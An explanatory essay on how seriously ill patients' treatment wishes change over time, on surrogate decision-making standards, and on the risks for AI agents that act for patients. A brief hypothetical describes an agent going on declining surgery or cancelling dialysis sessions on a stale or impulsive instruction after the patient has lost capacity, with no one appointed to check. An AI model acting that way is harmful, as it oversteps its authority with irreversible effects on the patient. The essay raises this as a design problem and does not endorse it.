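# Patients' Changing Preferences During Illness and AI Systems That Act for Them

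## Who decides for a patient, and what an AI system might be asked to do

Treatment preferences are the choices people make, or would make, about their own medical care, and they often change during an illness. Someone who says in good health that she would refuse a breathing machine may accept one when she needs it, and may feel differently again after a month in intensive care. Doctors, families and courts have rules about whose decision counts when a patient is too ill to speak. These rules are clear in most ordinary cases but much less clear when the patient has changed. Personal AI agents now book appointments and send messages for their users, health assistants explain test results, and researchers are testing models that estimate what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Any system that acts for a patient has to follow some version of the patient's wishes, so its designers also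 have to decide which version counts.

### The basic terms

A preference is what a person would choose among stated options at a given time. For example, a man with severe lung disease might prefer oxygen at home to a hospital bed this winter. A value is something a person cares about that gives reasons for their preferences. This man might prefer home because he values time with his wife.

The same value can support opposite preferences. Dialysis, which uses a machine to filter the blood when the kidneys fail, usually takes several hours at a clinic three times a week. It is a life-sustaining treatment, meaning that the patient would probably die soon without it. A woman who values her independence might refuse dialysis because she would hate being tied to the machine, or accept it because without it she would soon be too weak to live alone. People use the word "wishes" for both preferences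 and values, but a change in a patient's preferences does not prove that her values have changed.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that most accounts share: understanding the facts, appreciation (roughly, grasping that those facts apply to oneself), reasoning about the options, and making a choice. Some accounts also require that the person have values to reason from. The entry notes that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults have capacity. A doctor who thinks otherwise therefore needs grounds.

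A patient may have the capacity to make one decision but not another. A woman with moderate dementia may be able to say whether she wants a painkiller but unable to weigh the risks of a heart operation. The American Medical Association (AMA), in its code of ethics, asks doctors to keep involving such patients in their own care as far as possible, even when they have already named someone else to decide for them.

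Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement to treatment after hearing what matters about it. Lecturio's *Decision-making Capacity and Legal Competence*, a page from a medical teaching site, lists its key elements as competency, disclosure and voluntariness. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A capable patient who freely agrees to a hernia repair after the surgeon has explained the operation, its risks and the option of waiting has given informed consent. His agreement would carry much less weight if the surgeon had not mentioned waiting, or if his son had bullied him into the operation. A capable patient may also refuse treatment, including life-sustaining treatment.

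An advance directive is a set of instructions, or the naming of a decision-maker, that a capable person leaves in case they lose capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state". A signed form naming one's sister as decision-maker is also an advance directive. Advance care planning is the wider process of discussing and recording such wishes. The AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) recognizes both oral and written directives, and both advisory and formal statutory ones, though legislatures are often stricter about what binds a hospital. The instruction also has to reach the people giving the treatment. The AMA tells doctors to enter treatment decisions, such as forgoing dialysis, as orders in the medical record.

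A surrogate is a person who decides for a patient who lacks capacity. The AMA gives priority to the person the patient chose, for instance through a durable power of attorney for health care, a legal document that stays in force when the patient loses capacity. If the patient chose no one, a family member or someone else close to the patient can decide, as law and policy allow. For example, if a man is unconscious after a car crash and never named a surrogate, his wife will usually be the surrogate. If he has no one, the doctor should ask an ethics committee or a similar body for help in deciding what is best for him.

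Under the substituted judgment standard, a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided if capable. For example, a daughter who would accept a blood transfusion herself refuses one for her mother, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, because her mother would have refused it. The AMA says a surrogate can draw on the patient's preferences in a directive or the medical record, their views about how life should be lived, how they made sense of their own life story, and their attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.

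Under the best-interests standard, a surrogate should choose what is best for the patient. If a hospital knows nothing about an unconscious man except his injuries, whoever decides for him has to consider the pain and suffering that come with the intervention, its possible benefits, the impairments it might leave, and the quality of life as he would experience it. In practice, this has often meant asking what a reasonable person would want. The standard itself doesn't require such a generic answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on advance directives attributes the practice to people mostly using the standard when they know little about the patient.

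### The usual order of authority

Most of the literature, and the law in particular, arranges these standards in a fixed order:

1. If the patient has capacity, the patient's own present decision settles the matter.
2. If not, the surrogate and the doctors follow an advance directive, where one exists and covers the situation.
3. Without a directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working from what people know of the patient's past decisions and values.
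4. If that is impossible, because the patient never had capacity or because nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, the surrogate falls back on best interests.

The argument for this order starts from autonomy. Doctors should not impose their own idea of a good outcome on a patient who can decide. On the orthodox view, that duty continues after she loses capacity, and following her earlier decision, or working out the one she would have made, is the closest remaining option to letting her decide. Decisions rest on what is good for her only when nobody can find out what she wanted or would have wanted.

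The numbered steps overlap. The Stanford entry treats the directive as an aid to substituted judgment, and the AMA's code lists it first among the things a surrogate should consult in making that judgment. When a patient has decided in advance about exactly the situation that later arises, following that decision is a case of precedent autonomy, the authority of a capable person's earlier decision over their later care. More often the directive is vague or describes a slightly different situation, and the surrogate has to interpret it. The surrogate's discretion has limits. The AMA tells doctors to consult an ethics committee when a surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have decided, could not reasonably be in the patient's best interest, or primarily serves somebody else.

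The order gives less help than it seems to in two situations. Courts and lawyers first developed directives and substituted judgment for conditions such as permanent unconsciousness, in which the patient has no present wishes that could conflict with earlier ones. But dementia or a stroke can leave someone unable to make medical decisions and still plainly enjoying some things and hating others, and philosophers disagree about whether the earlier instructions should then prevail. The second situation involves capable patients, whose own decisions come first in the order. A capable patient may decide one thing on Monday and another on Friday, and the only rule is to follow the later decision.

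### Three jobs for an AI system

An AI system could execute, advise or predict. Executing means carrying out a capable patient's instructions, such as booking a scan, messaging the clinic or telling the hospital that she declines a biopsy. The patient has already decided, but the system could misread her or act on an instruction she has since dropped. Advising means helping a surrogate or clinician think the decision through. A human still decides, so the danger is that the advice steers the outcome. Predicting means estimating what a patient who cannot speak for herself would choose, as evidence for substituted judgment.

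None of this makes the software a surrogate, since the AMA's list of possible surrogates contains only people. But a system's role can change without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a patient tells her AI agent in May to decline any offer of surgery, then loses capacity in September. If the agent keeps declining, it is now applying an advance directive rather than following a capable patient's instruction. No one appointed it to do that or checked that what she said in May fits the operation now being offered.

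Agents that carry out everyday instructions are already a mass-market product. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot notices that a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*, but purchases within ChatGPT need the user's approval.

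Those are household errands, and medical booking has mostly developed differently. Since August, people have been able to book doctors' appointments in Google's Gemini app through the booking company Zocdoc (Fred Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini*). In September, Zocdoc extended the service to Amazon's health assistant and to search engines (Jasmine Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable Across Gemini*). It is still unclear how hospitals will treat patients' own agents more generally. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects these agents to arrive and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

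Some AI agents work for the clinic rather than the patient. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon Connect Health can now handle a clinic's routine incoming calls by itself, so a patient can book a visit, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation. Amazon says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers to staff when they have an urgent concern, are frustrated or ask for a human. But it isn't always obvious whether a request is routine. For example, a patient who calls to cancel every future dialysis session is refusing life-sustaining treatment, even though the request looks like a booking change.

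Clinicians have their own AI products for advice. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, announces improved clinical answers and agents that operate healthcare software. Assistants for the public mostly advise the patient. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in the United States in July, uses the medical records and Apple Health data that a user connects to explain results and help prepare questions for an appointment. OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT.

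Several details in OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* matter for people whose wishes may change. If memory is on, a conversation about health can create memories that personalise later ones, so a remark about dialysis could affect later conversations even after the patient's mood has changed. ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records, so it will not add the remark to the hospital chart. Users are meant to connect only their own records, and a surrogate who wanted help with a patient's papers would need a separate account or a separate project with uploaded files. The default permission has also become looser. At launch, ChatGPT asked before it used connected records. Since September, new connections start at "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has chosen another setting.

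Patients were more at ease than doctors with AI in care decisions, provided that human oversight remained, according to a survey that Thompson (2026) reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would choose is the job furthest from ordinary use. Researchers have built and tested models for it, but none of the products above offers it. The programme for the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), an American webinar series, covers tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care, tools that talk with patients and tools that assist clinicians during a visit, but not tools that predict patients' choices. The omission is weak evidence, since a hospital could be trying such a model without much publicity, but it is consistent with the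 lack of products.

### Ana's case

Ana, an invented patient, is 62 and her kidneys are failing. She has an AI assistant that handles her appointments and messages. Her preferences change, and then she loses the ability to express them.

- (a) Ana tells her assistant and her doctor that she never wants long-term dialysis. She has capacity, so this is her instruction, and on the AMA's broad definition it can also serve as an oral advance directive. The assistant may store the sentence and go on acting on it indefinitely. What exactly has she ruled out, and how long should anyone rely on it without asking her again?
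- (b) Her kidneys fail suddenly, and doctors start dialysis while she is too ill to take part in the decision. The AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 2* permits urgent treatment without consent when the patient cannot take part and no surrogate is available, and asks the doctor to obtain consent for ongoing treatment afterwards. That is an exception for missing consent, which is not the same as a known refusal, so a lot hangs on the word "long-term" in what she said. After three months on dialysis Ana has capacity and wants to continue. The usual order says that her present decision wins. Is there any reason to trust the new preference less because illness and treatment have helped to form it?
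- (c) In one bad week she asks to stop. Without dialysis she would probably die within weeks. If she says this to the assistant, it may be able to cancel her sessions in seconds. Has she decided to stop, or is she telling someone how bad the week has been, and who should find out before anybody acts?
- (d) A stroke then leaves her unable to decide. Her surrogate now has an instruction never to start, three months of wanting to go on, and a recent request to stop. The most recent of these may be the least considered, and the firmest came before she had any experience of dialysis. Which of them best shows what Ana would choose now, and how much should it count if she still seems to want something different?

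## How often patients' wishes change

Many seriously ill people change their treatment preferences, as Ana did, but published estimates of how many range from about 2% to more than 80%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers ask the question and what they count as a change. The figure matters to anyone who has to act on an old statement. Ana's remark about never wanting long-term dialysis is still good evidence years later if preferences rarely change, but it may be out of date within the year if they change every few months.

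### The 2025 review of seriously ill patients

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. Eleven dealt with advanced cancer, and the rest with heart failure, kidney failure or a mixture of illnesses. Depending on the study, researchers asked patients whether they would want life-sustaining treatment, where they would like to die, or whether their care should aim at a longer life or a more comfortable one. They recorded the same patients' answers two to seven times, over periods ranging from a single sitting to six years. In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer at least once.

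Studies with more assessments found more change. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated as good, each extra assessment was associated with a rise of seven percentage points in the proportion of patients who changed their wishes (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The reviewers found no significant effect of the length of follow-up, the gap between assessments, the type of illness, or an advance care planning programme between assessments. But 15 studies are very few for a regression, and Murali and colleagues call the results exploratory. Cancer studies, for instance, showed 17 points more change than the others, but the confidence interval ran from 6 points less to 40 points more, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

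The reviewers also looked inside the studies for what distinguished the patients who changed:

- **Health.** Changes went with a recent hospital stay and, in two studies, with having cancer rather than another illness. The results for poor well-being conflicted: in one study these patients were less likely to change their preferences, and in another they were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution.
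- **Mood.** Hopeless patients were more likely to move towards quality of life over length of life. Distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, in either direction.
- **Understanding of prognosis.** In three studies, patients with a mistaken idea of their outlook changed more often. In one of these, they tended to move towards aggressive treatment.

Nine studies examined demographics, and none found that age or gender made a difference. The results for education and ethnicity were mixed.

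Murali and colleagues found that patients' broad goals changed as often as their views on particular machines. But the goals in these studies were medical ones, such as living longer or being comfortable. A patient could switch between those and still care about the same things in life, so the finding doesn't show that values are as changeable as preferences.

Some features of the review raise its headline figure and others lower it. Where a study gave several estimates of change, the reviewers used the highest. If a study had found that 20% of patients changed their minds about ventilation and 40% about dialysis, it would have entered the review at 40%. Two of the ten high-change studies also came from a single trial of heart failure patients in Singapore, one reporting on treatment and the other on place of death, so the ten studies do not cover ten separate groups of people. A few studies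 lowered the figure by counting patients who dropped out as stable, though some of them had presumably changed their minds.

### Why earlier reviews found stability

Eleven years earlier, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*. Of the 59 relevant articles they found, 24 had usable figures, and in 17 of those (71%), more than 70% of preferences were stable. They excluded studies only about place of care, a subject Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues (2013) had covered in *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*.

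Murali and colleagues say the disagreement arose because the older reviews relied on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart. In a typical two-assessment study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), Barrio-Cantalejo, Simón-Lorda and colleagues gave 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada the same questionnaire twice, 18 months apart, and 86% did not change their preferences. That gap is not short, so the number of assessments may matter more here than the time between them.

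The two reviews also counted different things. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the percentage of people who were stable or the percentage of preferences that were, and these can differ widely. Suppose a questionnaire asks about ten treatments and each answer has a 95% chance of staying the same. Then 95% of preferences are stable, yet about 40% of patients change at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the answers change independently). The cut-offs differed too. One review counted studies in which more than 70% of preferences stayed the same, and the other counted studies in which at least half of patients changed, so a study in which 40% of patients changed would have looked unstable in the first review but not in the second.

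Differences in the patients studied do not explain the gap. In the 2014 review, hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older people without serious illness. All else equal, a review restricted to the seriously ill should therefore have found more stability.

The older evidence was also mixed. I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for doctors, described a two-year study in which nearly half of patients had inconsistent preferences, including some whose health had not changed. Having an advance directive made no difference. Auriemma and colleagues, by contrast, found more stability among people who had done advance care planning. They also found that preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. A three-year study fits that second finding. According to Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain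 stable as health declines* (2008), people who wanted aggressive care were among the most likely to change their minds. This mildly supports Ana's original refusal, though it doesn't show what people think once they have lived with the treatment they refused.

### What repeated asking does to the figure

"Changed at least once" is an awkward measure because it can only go up as patients are asked again. A patient who gives the same answer six times and a different one the seventh counts as unstable, whatever she answers later.

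Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of differing from the one before, independently of what happened earlier. With two assessments, 10% of patients will have changed their answer. With four, there are three chances to change, and the probability of never changing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so 27% will have changed at least once. In general the share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *p* is the chance of a difference and *n* the number of assessments.

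That calculation works whether or not the differences reflect real changes of mind. A stricter test is to assume that no patient changes her mind, but that one answer in ten is a mistake because she misread the question or was tired. The share of patients who appear to change their minds over n answers is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ.

| Assumption | 2 assessments | 4 assessments | 7 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
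| Each answer has a 10% chance of differing from the last | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| Preferences never change, but 10% of answers are slips | 18% | 34% | 52% |

In the second row, more than half of patients look unstable after seven assessments, although none of them has changed their mind. The share rises 34 points over five extra assessments, or about seven points each, which matches the slope in Murali and colleagues' regression. The match is partly luck, since the real studies differed in many other ways. Still, it means the regression can't show whether asking more often uncovers changes that would otherwise be missed or just collects more slips.

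The Singapore heart failure trial had one of the heaviest interview schedules. A policy brief from Duke-NUS, the medical school whose researchers wrote the review, reports that 200 patients were interviewed every four months for two years. Of these, 64% changed the type of care they preferred at least once and 66% changed their preferred place of death. If every patient completed all seven interviews, a 16% chance of a different answer from one interview to the next would be enough to produce the 64%. Describing the same result as about one in six patients giving a different answer four months later makes it sound less dramatic than saying two-thirds changed their minds.

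*The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 American patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. Each month the patients chose between care that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, and care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if they died sooner. After one month, 19% had changed their choice. Over the whole study, which lasted up to three months, 32% changed it at least once.

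These patients' answers did not become less stable as death approached, even though the share who had changed their answer at least once rose from 19% to 32%. Given that 74 patients gave a second follow-up interview and only 44 a third, about 36% would have changed at least once if answers had kept differing at the first month's rate, independently each time. The figure would be about 29% if every patient had a fixed preference and all the differences were slips. The observed 32% falls between the two, so we cannot tell from the totals whether patients were changing their minds or answering unreliably.

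Software that records what patients say will also log more changes the more often it talks to them. An assistant that talks to Ana every day will log far more reversals than a doctor who sees her twice a year, even if her preferences are at least as steady as those of the doctor's other patients.

### One cohort at 97% stable, another at 82% unstable

The lowest estimates of change come from the Netherlands. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed people who already had an advance directive, sending them questionnaires every 18 months for six years. At the start, 4,463 were members of a right-to-die association and 1,263 belonged to a Christian patients' association whose directive asks for proper care and rules out euthanasia. Among those who had experienced an event such as illness or bereavement,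 about 97% to 98% reported that their preferences had stayed the same or grown stronger. At most 1.6% reported a change in any one round, and the rest were unsure.

The cohort was large and six years is a long time, but the researchers never compared people's earlier and later choices. They only asked people who had reported a life event whether their views had changed. People can unintentionally answer that wrongly. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of 40 studies, *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, that false memories of earlier preferences are surprisingly common. Van Wijmen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated stability somewhat. They had also recruited people with unusually settled views, since only about 7% of the Dutch population had a directive.

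Changes to people's written directives hint that preferences shifted more often than people reported. In each round, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die association members who had been through a life event had altered their directive or written a new one. That is several times the share who reported changing their minds, but not every revision necessarily reflects a changed mind. Some members may have been clarifying what they had already written, and others may have been responding to new versions of the association's forms.

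Etkind and colleagues got a very different result from frail older people in South London. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020), they interviewed 82 people, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill, and went back to them after 12 and 24 weeks. Participants rated the importance of six things on a scale from 0 to 4: living longer, quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them, and staying out of hospital. They then picked the most important. (The study calls all six preferences, though in the terms used here several of them are values.)

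The participants' ratings were fairly stable. Depending on the item, between 61% and 86% of participants never changed their rating by more than one point, and living longer was the least stable of the six items. Their rankings were far less stable, with 82% changing their top choice at least once. Participants changed their top choice at 66% of opportunities, compared with the 83% expected if they had picked at random from the six items each time.

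Participants' rankings could be much less stable than their ratings because most participants rated five of the six items as important. When several things matter about equally, a small shift in how much one matters changes the ranking but barely changes the ratings. The unstable rankings are worrying for treatment decisions because many of those decisions force a choice between things a patient values. Ana cares about both her independence and her life, but whether she should have dialysis depends on which matters more to her, and this evidence suggests that could change.

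In longer interviews with 17 of the participants, changes in preference usually followed a new awareness of their own health. Preferences tended to stay the same when people had family support, when the preferences fitted their values, and when they had experience of care, whether good or bad. One woman who had disliked being in hospital, for example, still wanted to stay out of it. Some participants expected their preferences to stay the same but then gave different answers on the questionnaires, while others expected their preferences to change and they didn't.

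### The will to live, measured twice a day

Interviews held months apart cannot detect changes that last only a few hours. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day throughout their hospital stay. Will to live is a feeling rather than a treatment preference, since a person can badly want to live and still refuse a ventilator. But it is close to what Ana expresses when she asks to stop dialysis.

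The typical change was small, with a median under 10 millimetres whether the two marks were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change during their stay averaged 33 millimetres, a third of the scale, over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days. Frequent asking inflates these averages too, because the largest of many differences is bound to be bigger than the typical one. The best predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety and breathlessness, which doctors can often relieve, and general well-being. Their relative importance shifted over time.

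Fitting a trend to each patient's ratings averages out temporary lows. Psychiatric News reported a later analysis by Tataryn and Chochinov, also of 168 patients, which grouped them by how their will to live changed over time. It stayed roughly level in 72% of them, most often at a high level, fell in 18% and rose in 10%. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, did the same with 107 patients in Portugal and Spain who gave ratings once a day for 30 days. Will to live stayed level in 75%, fell in 22% and rose in 3%. In both studies, more than twenty years apart, about a quarter of patients near death had a rising or falling trend. For the rest, a sudden drop is more likely to be temporary than the start of a decline. Both samples leave out the sickest patients. In the 1999 study, only 29% of the patients admitted were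 well enough to take part and agreed to.

### Telling slips, swings and lasting changes apart

A survey that asks each person once cannot show whether that person's wishes change. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes these preferences as fluctuating extensively, but most of the studies it covers were one-off surveys. The share of patients wanting life-sustaining treatment ranged from 14% in one study to 81% in another, which is a difference between groups of patients.

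Asking a patient the same question twice can show that the answer changed, but not why. The most informative design is to ask each patient many times, with both short and long gaps, and plot how often two answers disagree against the time between them. Accidental errors in answering should be about as common an hour apart as a year apart, so if they are the only cause of disagreement, the line is flat. If pain or low mood shifts people's answers for a few days at a time, disagreement rises over the first days and then levels off. If preferences change lastingly, disagreement keeps rising for months.

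*The stability of older adults' judgments of fates better and worse than death*, a study by Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and others, asked older people to rate states such as coma and constant uncontrolled pain. According to the research summary *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, between a quarter and a third of those who first rated such a state as worse than death later rated it as better than death. More ratings changed when the interviews were further apart, which is some evidence that people's views had changed, since slips alone would not produce that pattern.

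A third answer also helps show whether a patient has changed her mind. If she moves from comfort care to life-prolonging care and stays there, she probably has. One patient in Jabbarian and colleagues' study alternated between the two in four successive interviews, starting with comfort care. She may have been torn, or her answer may have depended on how she felt that week. Monthly interviews aren't frequent enough to tell which, but a second interview the next day might have helped.

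Researchers can also check whether answers shift in a consistent direction after a particular event. Malhotra (2021) found that cancer patients who had been in hospital in the previous six months were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home (relative risk ratio 1.56) and half as likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution (0.50), compared with keeping the same preference. Careless answers would have shifted in both directions, so this is good evidence that some of the changes are real. It doesn't show how long they last, and a patient who has just had a miserable hospital stay might feel differently a few months later. Patients may also be adapting to their illness, or learning that it isn't what they had expected, and those changes can be permanent.

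Few studies have been designed to measure how often patients' wishes change. Of the 39 primary studies that Robinson and colleagues analysed, only eight measured preferences before and after a specific event, and four of those were about treatment for depression.

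## Adaptation to illness, and whether adapted wishes should be trusted

After three months on the treatment she once ruled out, Ana wants to continue. She may have gone through adaptation, the change in feelings, standards and goals by which people adjust to illness or disability. Healthy people tend to underestimate it, which is a reason to doubt what Ana said before her kidneys failed. But people can also get used to things nobody should have to put up with, so there might be reason to doubt her current wish too.

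### What healthy people expect and what patients report

Researchers often ask people to rate a state of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner (2013), in *Decision-making strategies*, give two classic comparisons. Sackett and Torrance found in 1978 that dialysis patients rated their health at 0.56, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39. In a 1990 study by Boyd and others, people with a colostomy (an opening in the belly through which the bowel empties into a bag) rated life with one at 0.92, compared with 0.80 among people without one.

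Health economists multiply ratings like these by years of life when they compare treatments. Ten years of dialysis are worth 5.6 years in perfect health by the patients' rating, but only 3.9 by the healthy people's. Adapting to dialysis doesn't mean liking it, since even the patients rated it far below perfect health.

The gap also appears when people talk about their lives as a whole. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected their daily lives to be miserable. This mismatch is the disability paradox. Still, nearly half of the group did not describe their lives as good.

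All three findings come from asking different people once each, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone adapted. The people who would have hated dialysis most may have refused it or stopped early, leaving more contented patients to answer the questionnaires.

### Changing views of ventilators and feeding tubes in ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerves that control movement and usually kills within a few years unless a ventilator takes over the patient's breathing. Some patients who live longer reach the locked-in state, in which they are fully conscious but can barely move or speak. Healthy people often regard this as one of the worst things that could happen to them.

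Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 Polish patients in this state. Nearly all answered by blinking or moving their eyes across an on-screen keyboard, and each interview took three to four hours. Seventeen were on invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through an opening in the windpipe, and all 17 said they would choose it again. Twelve of them had gone onto the ventilator in an emergency rather than by plan. The other two patients had declined invasive ventilation and used a mask. Only two of the 19 had a clinically significant wish to hasten their death.

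Eight of these 19 patients rated their present life below zero on a scale from −5, the worst time of their own life, to +5, the best. Only two patients did not choose invasive ventilation, so at least six of those eight wanted it. A low quality-of-life score was therefore a poor guide to whether someone in this group wanted to stay alive.

It is unclear how far the result applies to other patients. The researchers emailed 103 families and interviewed 19 patients, all with a live-in carer. Most patients whose disease progressed quickly had died before they could take part. Polish law also provides no way to stop invasive ventilation once it has begun. Someone who cannot leave a situation has a strong motive to accept it, and a single interview can't show how many of the 17 would have stopped ventilation if they could.

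*A prospective study of preferences and actual treatment choices in ALS* asked 121 patients early in the disease what they thought of two treatments, then followed them for a median of 12 months. Of those who had found a tracheostomy (the opening for a ventilator) acceptable, 20% had one during that time, compared with 3.4% of those who had not favoured it. For a feeding tube into the stomach, the figures were 48.5% and 8.1%. Early preferences did predict later treatment, but some of the patients who were against a treatment may not have needed it yet. Refusing a ventilator while breathing comfortably doesn't show that a patient would still refuse one when they needed it.

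Interviews give a better idea of how people come to accept what they once ruled out. In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) studied Dutch ALS patients who were considering a feeding tube or living with one. A patient called Piet had once said he would not want to go on if he needed a tube. He had also said he never wanted to be in a wheelchair, but by the time of the interview he was asking his wife to push him so that they could go out together. *Coping and end-of-life decision-making in ALS* (Spoden, Wenzel and colleagues, 2024) describes a German patient called Tom, who recalled that after his diagnosis he could not imagine using a wheelchair. He later accepted a tracheostomy in an emergency, stayed on the ventilator to see his child grow up, and had been living with it for ten years.

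Patients' wishes can move towards less treatment as well as more. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* (Bublitz, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on ventilators who had each seen losing the ability to communicate as the limit for continuing treatment. One, the father of a young daughter, had said he would reconsider treatment if his eye-tracking computer failed. When it became unreliable, he instead proposed a further six-month trial, and he later asked for intensive care when he caught pneumonia. The other lost hope after repeated infections and began to think about stopping treatment while he could still communicate.

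### Why healthy people misjudge illness

One explanation is that people who imagine an illness concentrate on what it would take away. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, calls this the focusing illusion. When people are asked about dialysis, they picture the needles and the clinic chair and forget that there are usually four days a week without either. Patients also have other parts of their lives to think about.

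This explanation gets some support from conditions that people don't adapt to. *Adaptation and illness severity* (Jølstad, 2023) reports that chronic pain has a large and lasting effect on well-being, and that people with depression rate their own health lower than the general public does. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that people normally stop noticing a steady situation, but that pain and depression keep drawing their attention. If that is right, healthy people overestimate how bad it is to live with conditions that patients stop noticing, and underestimate the effect of those that keep drawing attention. It also means that nobody should assume a patient will adapt to every condition.

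Healthy people may also underestimate how well they would adjust. In an essay quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), the sociologist Tom Shakespeare describes several kinds of adjustment. A paralysed person finds another way of getting about, and a keen walker who once needed a ten-mile ramble comes to be satisfied with half a mile. The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment by Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, which Desmond and colleagues describe. When the researchers drew people's attention to the ways they might adapt to a chronic illness or disability, the gap between healthy people's estimates and patients' own shrank. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups because the estimates shifted when the researchers changed only what people were thinking about.

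A third possibility is that people project their present feelings onto the future. Desmond and colleagues call this mistake the hot–cold empathy gap. People who are calm and comfortable underestimate what they will want when they are not. Before labour, for example, women underestimate how much they will want an epidural, and people addicted to opioids underestimate their future cravings soon after a dose. The gap could explain why a patient who refused a ventilator in a quiet consulting room accepts one while fighting for breath. But because this evidence concerns states that last hours or days, it explains less convincingly why people who have been on dialysis for years rate it higher than outsiders do. The gap also works in the other direction, since a patient having a wretched week may be unable to imagine feeling better.

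The last explanation is that patients and healthy people use the rating scale differently. A woman of 80 with bad knees may call her health "7 out of 10" because she is comparing herself with other women of 80. Graham reports that people rate their health against others about their age, and that they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. But Graham concludes from the research that this can't be the main cause of the gap. The Polish interviews also suggest this, because using the numbers differently could move a patient's rating from 4 to 7 but wouldn't explain why someone would choose a ventilator again.

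A single forecast could go wrong in all four of these ways, but they have different implications for Ana. If she misjudged dialysis because she overlooked the rest of her life or her own ability to adjust, her earlier refusal rested on a mistake. If only her use of the scale has changed, we learn nothing new about what she wants from a higher score.

### Is it really a paradox?

Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, responded directly to Albrecht and Devlieger. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study of people with disabilities, Koch questioned whether the paradox existed and suggested that social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could explain the reports. A woman who uses a wheelchair and has a secure income, an accessible flat and good friends may have a good life, which is surprising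 only if we assumed that the wheelchair would determine how good her life was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes the related point that the common view of disability as harmful grew out of attention to disability in isolation, with little thought for the harm caused by other people and badly designed surroundings.

Interviews with stroke survivors fit Koch's suggestion. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight people who called their health good or excellent despite significant disability with seven who called it fair or poor despite hardly any. The first group mostly felt well supported and in control of their recovery, while the second talked more about pain, tiredness, low mood and worry. Because the study had so few people, all chosen for this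 mismatch, it can't show how common either pattern is or the direction of any influence. A cheerful person, for example, may attract more help or may notice it more.

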